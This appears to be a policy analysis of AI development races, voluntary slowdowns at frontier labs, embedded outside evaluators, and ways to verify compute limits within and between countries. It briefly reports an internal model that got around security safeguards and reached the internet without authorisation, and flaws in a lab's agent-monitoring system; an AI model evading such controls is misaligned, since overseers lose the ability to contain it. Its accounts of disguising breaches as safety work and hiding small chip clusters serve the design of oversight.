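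Restraint also depends on how quickly a rival can detect cheating. Suppose the developers play the original prisoner's dilemma every month for ten months, and each promises to slow until it catches the other racing. If both keep their promises, each earns 30. A developer that cheats from the start earns 16 if the rival notices after two months, but 34 if the rival takes eight. Quick detection can therefore make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. It works less well when the developers know when the race will end, because one that cheats only in the last two months earns 32 and leaves the rival no time to respond.

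Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a company that cheats on an agreement to slow down gets a head start. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a longer gap between internal progress and deployment makes pacing harder to sustain. Better monitoring can also make slowing down harder. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped may prefer to stop second, and if both firms wait, both keep racing. Very fast detection or enough trust removes this problem. If each firm strongly suspects that the other will never stop, both race until disaster.

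The size of one country's lead also affects whether each country pauses or races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both fear catastrophe enough, both pause. If they are nearly level and fear losing the race more than catastrophe, both race. Between these cases, they face a coordination game. The leader may also pause while the country behind races, hoping to overtake it. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive, because racing might win nothing.

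Two members of that team work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 call for a prohibition. They concede that there is little room for a stable moratorium now but, citing polls and expert statements, expect that room to grow as the perceived danger does. Governments would have to share that perception, though, and President Trump has called the fears a hoax.

Researchers disagree about how a country that is behind would behave. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a trailing country does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, provided the rivalry is only moderate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links falling behind to less safe choices, but this link comes from exploratory analysis of a short, simplified race in which the risk fell only on the player who took it.

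### How rivals wear down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of an AI race. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

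When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds ε to the risk whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n* with *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that number is above 1. So once teams are below full safety, doubling the number of teams halves their safety level.

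If each team knows its own capability, the weaker ones take more risks. If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows, and sets its safety at the lead divided by *e*. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
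| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A race usually becomes more dangerous when more teams join or when teams have more information about capabilities. Extra teams don't add danger, however, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners does. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and a weak team is unlikely to beat a large field.

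Armstrong and his colleagues' result about information seems to count against more disclosure by AI companies, but it assumes that the slightest advantage guarantees a win. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) showed that the result depends on how decisive a small lead is. If luck also matters, rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, and this can outweigh the corner-cutting by rivals who discover that they are level. They also considered the possibility that the losers' AI causes a disaster, which makes the race more dangerous because each side is tempted to rely on the other's precautions.

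Knowing whether a rival is keeping a promise is also different from knowing how capable it is. The teams in the 2013 model cannot make promises, so the model gives no reason to avoid checking whether rivals are keeping an agreement they have made.

### How close the rivals are

Parekh reports that Amodei estimates the leading US companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. In 2025, MIRI's researchers estimated that lead at about six months. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, so they trail the leading American models by at least as much as China's best models do.

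These are rough judgements, and they may misstate the leads by months because a company's best model may be available only to its staff. A lead of a given length is also a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. If AI now improves twice as quickly as it used to, a three-month lead gives the same advantage in capability as a six-month lead did before.

By these estimates, American companies are almost level with one another, a condition that encourages racing in most of the models. Anthropic's safety policy follows a similar logic, since its remaining promises to delay a dangerous model do not cover a close race with a careless competitor. The United States has a longer lead over China than its companies have over one another, so it has somewhat more room to slow down than any one of them does.

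### The commercial prize

A company can call for restraint while pursuing commercial plans, as Anthropic did over the summer. According to The Next Web, Anthropic filed confidentially on 1 June to list its shares, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Later that week it called for a coordinated slowdown but did not pause on its own, and on 9 June it released a new model, Claude Fable 5, which topped every major benchmark. In September OpenAI said it would not list its shares in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts, ABC News reported. Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share.

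If a company is publicly listed, investors who think a delay was unwise can sell their shares on any trading day. Companies also commit money to chips and data centres well before the models that will use them earn anything, so a delay can postpone revenue while the bills remain due. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission.

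*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much the prize for commercial leadership speeds up a race. In its model, three equal companies start with AI that can automate the engineering side of AI research and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, each puts half its computing power into capabilities research, and they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all instead devoted the same share to research, set to maximise their joint profits, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

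In Gan's figures, a racing company will delay another month only if doing so lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.083, a drop of roughly eight percentage points when the risk is small. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. The gap is so large because a company acting alone wants its profits sooner and counts only a third of the danger its speed creates. Any delay also improves its rivals' chances of winning the prize, which accounts for most of the gap.

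Gan also tested what happens if one company cuts its research to the very low level of the common rule while the other two choose their own levels. The rivals slow down a little, from using half their computing power for research to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. If the one company cuts to a less extreme 5% of its computing power, the risk falls to 65%, compared with 40% if all three did the same.

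These figures illustrate a mechanism rather than measure the industry. Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, and chose the strength of competition that produces that spending in the model. If the starting chance of catastrophe is 25%, the common rule still helps, but it removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. The model also leaves out companies' revenue from customers during the race, which could make slowing down easier or harder.

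### Anthropic's test of restraint

The measures Anthropic announced on 30 November are a small real-world test of whether one company can slow down and get others to do the same. The company acted voluntarily, and Amodei said no security incident caused the training delay.

| Step | What Anthropic did | Probable cost |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Kept each new frontier model out of capabilities research for two weeks after training | About two days of research per model, if each is 1.2 times as useful as the last |
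| Training delay | Moved the next pretraining run from November to January at the earliest | Two or three days' delay to dangerous capabilities, by Lifland's estimate, and a later product |
| Staff | Moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with over 100 more to follow | Slower capabilities research, by an unknown amount |
| Releases | Paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse detection improves | Lost sales |

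The wait and the training delay took little time from research. The staff moves may slow it more, because the people moved came from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, and the next group includes several of the company's most senior capabilities leads. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model. So the company has shown that it will give up some sales and talent, but it has not yet given up much speed. In the two-player game, it is still much closer to racing than to slowing. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the training delay if its safety and security work was not satisfactory by January, and that it might lengthen the wait.

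OpenAI published its own essay within hours, proposing moving limits on superintelligence but no waiting period. Lotz reports that OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also published a safety framework on 18 November covering a frontier model's whole life, and that Amodei acknowledges in a footnote to his essay that OpenAI has assessed the risks of internal training and use since the summer. Lotz mentions no matching step by Google, Meta or xAI.

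A few days is too short to judge the rivals' response. So far, companies have been more willing to match each other on safety checks than on slowing down. When Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, OpenAI almost immediately promised to follow, and by the end of the month six companies had signed the White House Accord, which includes outside auditors or evaluators. The accord doesn't limit speed, and Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before because each company would still gain as much by hurrying.

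Amodei admits that a company trying to lead by example influences others more when it is ahead, but that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. If Anthropic slowed enough to make a large difference by itself, it would probably lose the lead that makes others pay attention.

### Competition law

Rivals in a coordination game could promise one another to slow down, but such a promise may be illegal for American companies. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without considering their benefits, and judge others under a "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting. A shared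 safety test would therefore be easier to defend than an agreement to improve products more slowly, which would directly deprive customers of improvements.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers filed a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

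According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint rests almost entirely on executives' public statements. Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knowingly took a legal risk, but do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

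The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. The leaders' September statements set no common speed, date or rule, and several companies can reach the same view without a pact. But the case gives lawyers at every AI company a reason to discourage the detailed talks that a real agreement would need.

Congress could reduce companies' legal risk by exempting a specified kind of agreement, such as a common waiting period, from US competition law. A promise from the Justice Department not to prosecute would protect them less, because consumers could still sue. Either measure would have to exclude agreements about prices and customers, or companies could use safety talks as cover for a cartel. An exemption would allow companies to make an agreement but would not require xAI or a Chinese developer to join. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would avoid most of the problem, because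 companies would not need to agree with one another first.

Altman is right that OpenAI can work on safety without waiting for an exemption, because Section 1 covers agreements, not decisions a company makes independently. OpenAI can delay its own model, give evaluators access, publish safety research or move staff without permission. But the legal risk begins when it tells a competitor that it will slow down if the competitor does, and in a coordination game both companies need that assurance.

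## Checking limits inside companies

Two companies may each be willing to slow down if the other does, but each needs a way to check that the other has. Suppose a law requires companies to wait 60 days after training a new model before using it to make later models more capable. If a company finishes training on 1 March, its staff may test the model for safety and sell it to customers during the wait, but people outside the company cannot tell whether they are also using it to improve later models before 30 April.

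### What an inspector would need to see

An inspector would start with the training schedule, because the waiting period begins the day training ends. Records of when the company saved each version of the model would stop it from claiming that training had ended earlier than it did. They would also show whether the company had trained a second model on the new one's answers, which can transfer much of the new model's skill to a model with a different name.

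The inspector would next check logs of internal use to see which model handled each request, which person or program made it, and for what project. Brinsa notes that one of the most useful dates in METR's study of Anthropic was the day each model became available to most employees. Nobody could read every log, but the inspector could check a random sample. If 1% of sessions break the rule, a sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the inspector recognises only half of the breaches, the sample has to be about 600 for the same chance of catching one.

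This works only if the logs are complete. According to Bot Mutiny, in October METR and Redwood Research reported vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI had been using to monitor its AI agents.

The inspector would also compare the logs with the company's total computing power. A company with 100,000 chips has 144 million chip-hours available over 60 days. If the logs don't account for 5% of those hours, the gap equals 5,000 chips running for all 60 days. Repairs and idle time might explain some of the gap, and electricity records and cloud bills would help the inspector check the rest. These records would be the main evidence of whether a company was complying with a cap on research compute.

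Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how companies allocate compute, how much research AI does, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic published its own figures and said outside evaluators would monitor measures like these. Midway through METR's study, however, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split compute between capabilities and safety, according to Bot Mutiny. METR therefore did not verify this split, which a research cap would depend on.

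Inspectors can use interviews to learn what the records leave out. According to Brinsa, an Anthropic researcher said that staff had once passed over some ideas that would have needed a day or two of coding, and that AI now let them test many more. A list of completed experiments would not show an inspector the ones people used to skip. Interviews could also reveal that everyone on a "robustness" project was really trying to raise coding scores.

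### Breaches that look like safety work

A 60-day law would probably exempt safety research, as Anthropic's 14-day rule does. A company that wanted to cheat could then use the model openly and describe the work as safety research, which some of it would be.

| What the company records | How it could also speed up capabilities research | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| A test of whether the model can make training code faster | Engineers keep the faster code | Whether the code appears in later training runs |
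| Writing examples of honest behaviour to train the next model | The examples also teach coding or reasoning | A sample of the examples, and who ordered them |
| Searching the company's software for security flaws | The model makes the software more efficient as well | Every change the model made |
| Watching an older model's research agents for misbehaviour | The new model points out their bugs and suggests better experiments | What its warnings contain and who receives them |
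| Investigating why a model fails | The explanation leads to a compute multiplier | Whether the next model's design uses the finding |

The training-code example is realistic. Evaluators need to know how good a new model is at AI research, and the obvious way to find out is to have it do some. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, for example, its tests included a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The company could restrict access to the results until the wait ended. That would work fairly well for code, but engineers would remember any good ideas they had already seen.

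Small violations may not matter much. If each new model makes research 1.2 times as fast as the last, a company that entirely ignored a 60-day wait would gain about 10 days per model, and one that broke the rule in a tenth of its research would gain about one day. Inspectors could concentrate on large violations, which involve many people and chips and are harder to disguise. Companies would gain much more by cheating on a nine-month restriction, so it would need closer inspection.

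### Evaluators at Anthropic

Amodei promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR the kind of access employees have. It had also chosen SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

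Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, a workspace, and access to internal tools similar to the access its own risk assessment teams have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. However, Anthropic can require redactions within categories of sensitive information set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

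Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and that they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Some of the evaluators it chose are less convincingly independent than others. Accenture, for example, has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy, because it announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to business customers.

On the day of the announcement, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that inconsistent testing methods make results hard to compare, and that evaluators who test only a model can miss the effect of its "harness", the software that lets it act as an agent. A weaker model with a better harness may outperform a stronger one. During a waiting period, a company could therefore speed up its research without breaking the rule by improving the harness around its old, permitted model. Using a harness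 designed by the new model would be a breach, so an inspector would have to trace who or what wrote it.

### What METR could see and publish

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the best evidence so far of how much a company will show outsiders. METR began the study on 12 August, a month before Amodei's promise. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens (the units in which companies sell model use) and used most of them for data analysis.

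Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR says the access covered measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used in each, test scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews. An inspector checking compliance with a wait or a research cap would want much of the same material. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, although Brinsa says the access exceeded METR's expectations.

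METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything non-public and removed most of the strongest evidence that progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning about it.

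Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is hard for supporters of pacing to dismiss, since publishing the compute multipliers Anthropic has found would speed up everyone else.

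An earlier exercise went more smoothly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, apart from the redactions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Companies may be more willing to let outsiders write about how agents misbehave than about why research is speeding up. If so, inspectors enforcing a limit on the pace of research will meet more secrecy than inspectors who look only at safety.

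The terms for METR's embedded team are somewhat better on paper, because Anthropic can redact only material in the agreed categories. They are also better than the terms for the Mythos 5.1 assessment, in which METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. But Anthropic still decides any dispute about what counts as sensitive.

### How well supervisors inside banks have worked

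Anthropic compares its evaluators to resident bank examiners, government officials who work inside the largest banks. The two are alike mainly in that they work inside the companies they check. A US bank cannot legally send its examiners home, refuse them its records or overrule their findings, and their agency can fine it or order it to stop a risky practice. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gets most of its money from compulsory fees on those banks, which they can't withhold after a bad report. The evaluator METR takes no money from Anthropic but depends on it for access, which Anthropic gives voluntarily and could withdraw.

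Even with those powers, resident examiners have missed serious problems. About 65 of them worked on site at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when its traders lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had omitted data about the losing portfolio from its regular reports to the regulator. At Wells Fargo, examiners learned in 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints related to sales targets. The regulator admitted in 2017 that it had not followed up on them properly. By then, the bank had acknowledged that staff might have opened around two million accounts without customers' permission.

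Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in 2020 that, on average, banks that got more attention from supervisors held safer loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less. So close supervision seems to make banks somewhat safer, but it doesn't reliably protect against a bank that hides something or a supervisor who doesn't act on a warning. An AI company that kept one research cluster out of its accounts would be in much the same position as JPMorgan's traders.

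METR also publishes its findings, whereas bank examiners keep most of theirs secret. Other researchers therefore have a chance to notice when METR has been too lenient, at least where Anthropic has not removed the evidence.

### Independence, numbers and secrets

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audited. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has also questioned evaluators' independence.

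METR has shown that it will criticise Anthropic. In May it said of the company's report on the risks of automated research, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion", and it later found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed a warning threshold the company thought it had not reached. METR also has funding from elsewhere, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. These facts rebut the suspicion that METR simply approves whatever Anthropic does, but they do not rebut Gyges's point about authority. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

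The prospect of a job at the company being evaluated is another source of pressure. One member of the team that studied Anthropic had discussed a role there, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review the person's work. US law goes further for banks, barring senior examiners from working for a bank they recently supervised until a year after they leave the regulator. A similar rule for AI evaluators would be easy to write, though it might deter some of the few people who can do the work.

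Few people understand frontier research well enough to do these checks. METR's study took about 27 weeks of one person's work to answer one question at one company, and checking that companies observe a waiting period would be a permanent job. If each of the six companies that have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December had a team of six auditors, they would need 36 people who understood frontier research. JPMorgan alone had nearly twice that many bank examiners. AI could read most of the logs, but people would still have to judge whether a disputed experiment was safety work.

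Companies also worry that inspectors will leak their secrets. METR (2026) sorts confidential information into six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. But evaluators who hold several companies' secrets become an attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and used up a substantial amount of its credit. Others probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either case, and has since spent more on security. A company could reduce the risk by letting inspectors read its records only on its own computers, as an embedded team can.

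Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own views, doubts that checking promises should be the priority. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that investigators should instead produce and publish much more evidence about the risk of losing control of AI. If they publish what they relied on, companies can copy one another's methods, outside scientists can join the debate, and everyone can see which evaluators are good.

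Her objection is much stronger against a capability checkpoint than against a waiting period. A checkpoint depends on judging whether the evidence for a model's safety is sufficient, and nobody has a settled way to do that. Whether researchers used a particular model before a waiting period ended on 30 April is an ordinary question of fact, apart from disputes over what counts as safety work. An evaluator could answer "yes" or "no" without revealing trade secrets. The public would then have to trust the evaluator, which Cotra wants to avoid, but a second evaluator or a government agency could check the answer against the same unredacted records.

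### Whether staff can talk to outsiders

Inspectors would learn more from interviews if employees felt free to answer. On 9 October, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

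The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public statements don't establish who is right. OpenAI may have had a reasonable confidentiality rule that the researchers broke, or it may have used the rule to punish them for being too frank with an evaluator. Either way, a colleague METR asks about a breach now has to wonder which answers could get them fired. Embedded evaluators who can read the records depend less on what employees are willing to say, but they still need someone to tell them where to look.

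A company could remove much of the doubt by stating in writing that staff may answer any question from an embedded evaluator and that the evaluator is responsible for keeping the answer confidential. The law currently offers only partial protection. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate, but it doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR.

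## Checking limits between countries

An evaluator working inside Anthropic can find out whether the company is keeping to a waiting period. But the Chinese government would have little reason to trust that evaluator, and the US government would be just as wary of one chosen in Beijing. Each government needs evidence it can gather or test itself, and most proposals for getting that evidence start with AI chips.

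Unlike data and algorithms, chips are physical objects, and very few factories make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and does most of the packaging that joins them to their memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher guesses that about three factories make all the processors for leading AI chips. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. An H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them draws as much power as a town.

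Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the checking into three jobs: following new chips from the factory to a monitored data centre, watching what the chips do there, and finding undeclared chips. They expect governments to manage the first two even if an agreement has to cover quite small clusters. As a last resort, governments can halt chip production or switch off a monitored data centre. Finding undeclared chips gets much harder as clusters shrink, and an agreement that misses them limits only the computing power its members declare.

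### Finding the chips

A chip registry would list every AI chip with its owner and location. Governments could then compare the number of chips factories made with the number data centres declared. Companies would have to reveal who bought chips and how many, but nothing about their models or code.

No international registry of AI chips exists, but public records already cover most of them. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributes about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would reduce the number of unaccounted-for chips to roughly a million, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Meeting Plan A's goal of locating 98.5% of existing chips would still leave about 300,000 unlocated.

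Smuggling can make sales records an unreliable measure of how many chips a country has. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had taken chips with the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. China could declare these chips when it joined an agreement, but the United States would have no reliable sales records to check the declaration against.

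Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission and reveal little beyond a site's location and rough size. Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical lower limit for detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. A data centre of that size can fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them stands out. In one test, software that looked for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it.

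A cluster of 1,000 chips needs only the sort of chiller a hospital or supermarket might have. One hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

Electricity records can help identify data centres, which use a lot of power at a steady rate, day and night. But smelters and cryptocurrency mines do the same, and the method only works if the power company hands over its records. A cluster of 100 chips would be hard to pick out because it uses about as much power as a mid-sized business, and the United States alone has millions of such businesses.

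These limits apply only if nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined government could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Their figure of 10,000 chips for sites in the open is based on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

### How small a hidden cluster could be

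Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, as MIRI's draft does, and each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A run of that size needs 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds (10²⁴ ÷ 4 × 10¹⁴), or about 29,000 chip-days. The time it takes depends on the number of chips:

| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time if better algorithms cut the work tenfold | How the site would look |
|---|---|---|---|
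| 16 | 5 years | 6 months | Uses as much power as 16 homes |
| 100 | 10 months | 1 month | Fits in a container |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 3 days | Has cooling like a supermarket's |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 7 hours | Satellites can usually find it |

(Scher and colleagues' figure of two years for 16 chips implies that each works about two and a half times as fast, which is possible with less precise arithmetic.)

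A secret project with 1,000 chips could break the cap in a month, and satellites would probably miss the building. Governments would have to rely on chip records, intelligence and informants to enforce a cap this low.

Better algorithms make small clusters more useful to a cheat. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given result falls to a third each year. At that rate, in about two years 100 chips could do in a month what takes 1,000 chips a month today. Governments would have to keep lowering both the cap and the number of chips that people could own without declaring them.

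A higher cap on training computation is much easier to check. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training above a limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At 10²⁷, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need 79 years to break the rule, and even 100,000 chips would need more than nine months. But developers could legally use a thousand times as much computation as under the strictest cap. Governments that can't find small clusters may have to choose between a strict limit that is hard to enforce and a looser one that allows more dangerous models.

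The chips that countries accumulate during a pause cause a similar problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop advancing AI while their computing power keeps growing. A secret project then needs less and less time to catch up with the frozen frontier, so the other country has less time to respond. The agreement holds only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains by cooperating. In one example, the agreement lasts 18.9 months, or 25.5 months if both countries also do matching safety research that each can verify. Halving the cost of monitoring as well extends it to 31.8 months. These durations depend on Gan's assumptions, but cheaper monitoring would lengthen the agreement in any version of the model where the cost of monitoring ends cooperation.

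### Watching the declared chips

Once governments know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks, so that anyone who evaded one would still have to evade the others. One layer uses features built into the chips, and two use separate devices attached to them. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Most of its authors work at the research organisation RAND.

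Inspectors can use existing technology to visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could start immediately if they agreed to admit each other's inspectors. But a camera only shows that a chip is still in its rack. To learn what the chip is computing, inspectors need either the company's records or measuring equipment.

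AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, where they could read messages, code and computing logs but not change anything. They could then check whether companies were following detailed rules, such as a ban on AI agents doing research without people. The essay argues that companies would lose few more secrets this way, because spies and staff who change jobs already carry so many away.

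That seems optimistic. An inspector would legally get nearly all the secrets, more than a spy gets by risking arrest. Anthropic, which kept most of METR's best evidence out of a public report, would presumably be even more reluctant to show its compute multipliers to a Chinese official. Since China is behind, it would also learn more from American code than the United States would from Chinese code. The US government might still accept that loss if the alternative was an agreement it couldn't check.

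Network taps, devices on the cables between chips, could show whether a cluster did the work its owner declared, without letting foreign inspectors read the data. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how this could work. Each device makes a short cryptographic fingerprint of the data that passes through it. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the data, but it would be different if anyone changed the data. The company later takes the code and data it says it used to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the material matches the fingerprints, then run each country's tests on it, and only the results leave the building.

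Both governments would have to trust the network taps and make sure that no other connection carried data around them. Because a tap is much simpler than an AI chip, the two countries could inspect it or manufacture it together. Engineers have not yet shown that network data can prove a cluster ran only the declared work. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware company Amodo describes an early attempt, a pilot it is building that combines taps with repeated calculations on a rack of Nvidia H200s.

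**Limits on links between chips.** Governments could also make large training runs impractical by slowing the connections between groups of chips, because the groups have to keep exchanging updates to the model during training. For a model with 100 billion weights of two bytes each, one full update is 200 gigabytes, which would take more than five hours to send over a link that carries 10 megabytes a second. The same link could carry the text of thousands of conversations with a finished model.

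This method reveals almost no secrets, since inspectors check the cables and never see the code. Scher and Thiergart think companies could do it with minor changes to existing equipment. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and slow links to everything else. By the calculation above, though, 128 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP on their own in about seven and a half months, so a strict cap would need smaller groups or a second kind of check. Researchers are also finding ways to train models with less communication between sites, which would make the limits less effective.

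A server at a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Because the signal can't travel faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. A server in Singapore that got such a reply could rule out Beijing as the chip's location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the method doesn't reveal a chip's exact position or the data it is processing. The method also can't show whether the chip is training a model. It depends on a secret key inside the chip, which has to be secure against tampering.

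American officials want location checks mainly to catch smugglers. In 2024, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published by a Georgetown University research centre in September 2026, is more cautious. It favours signal-based checks followed by physical inspections, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", and warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

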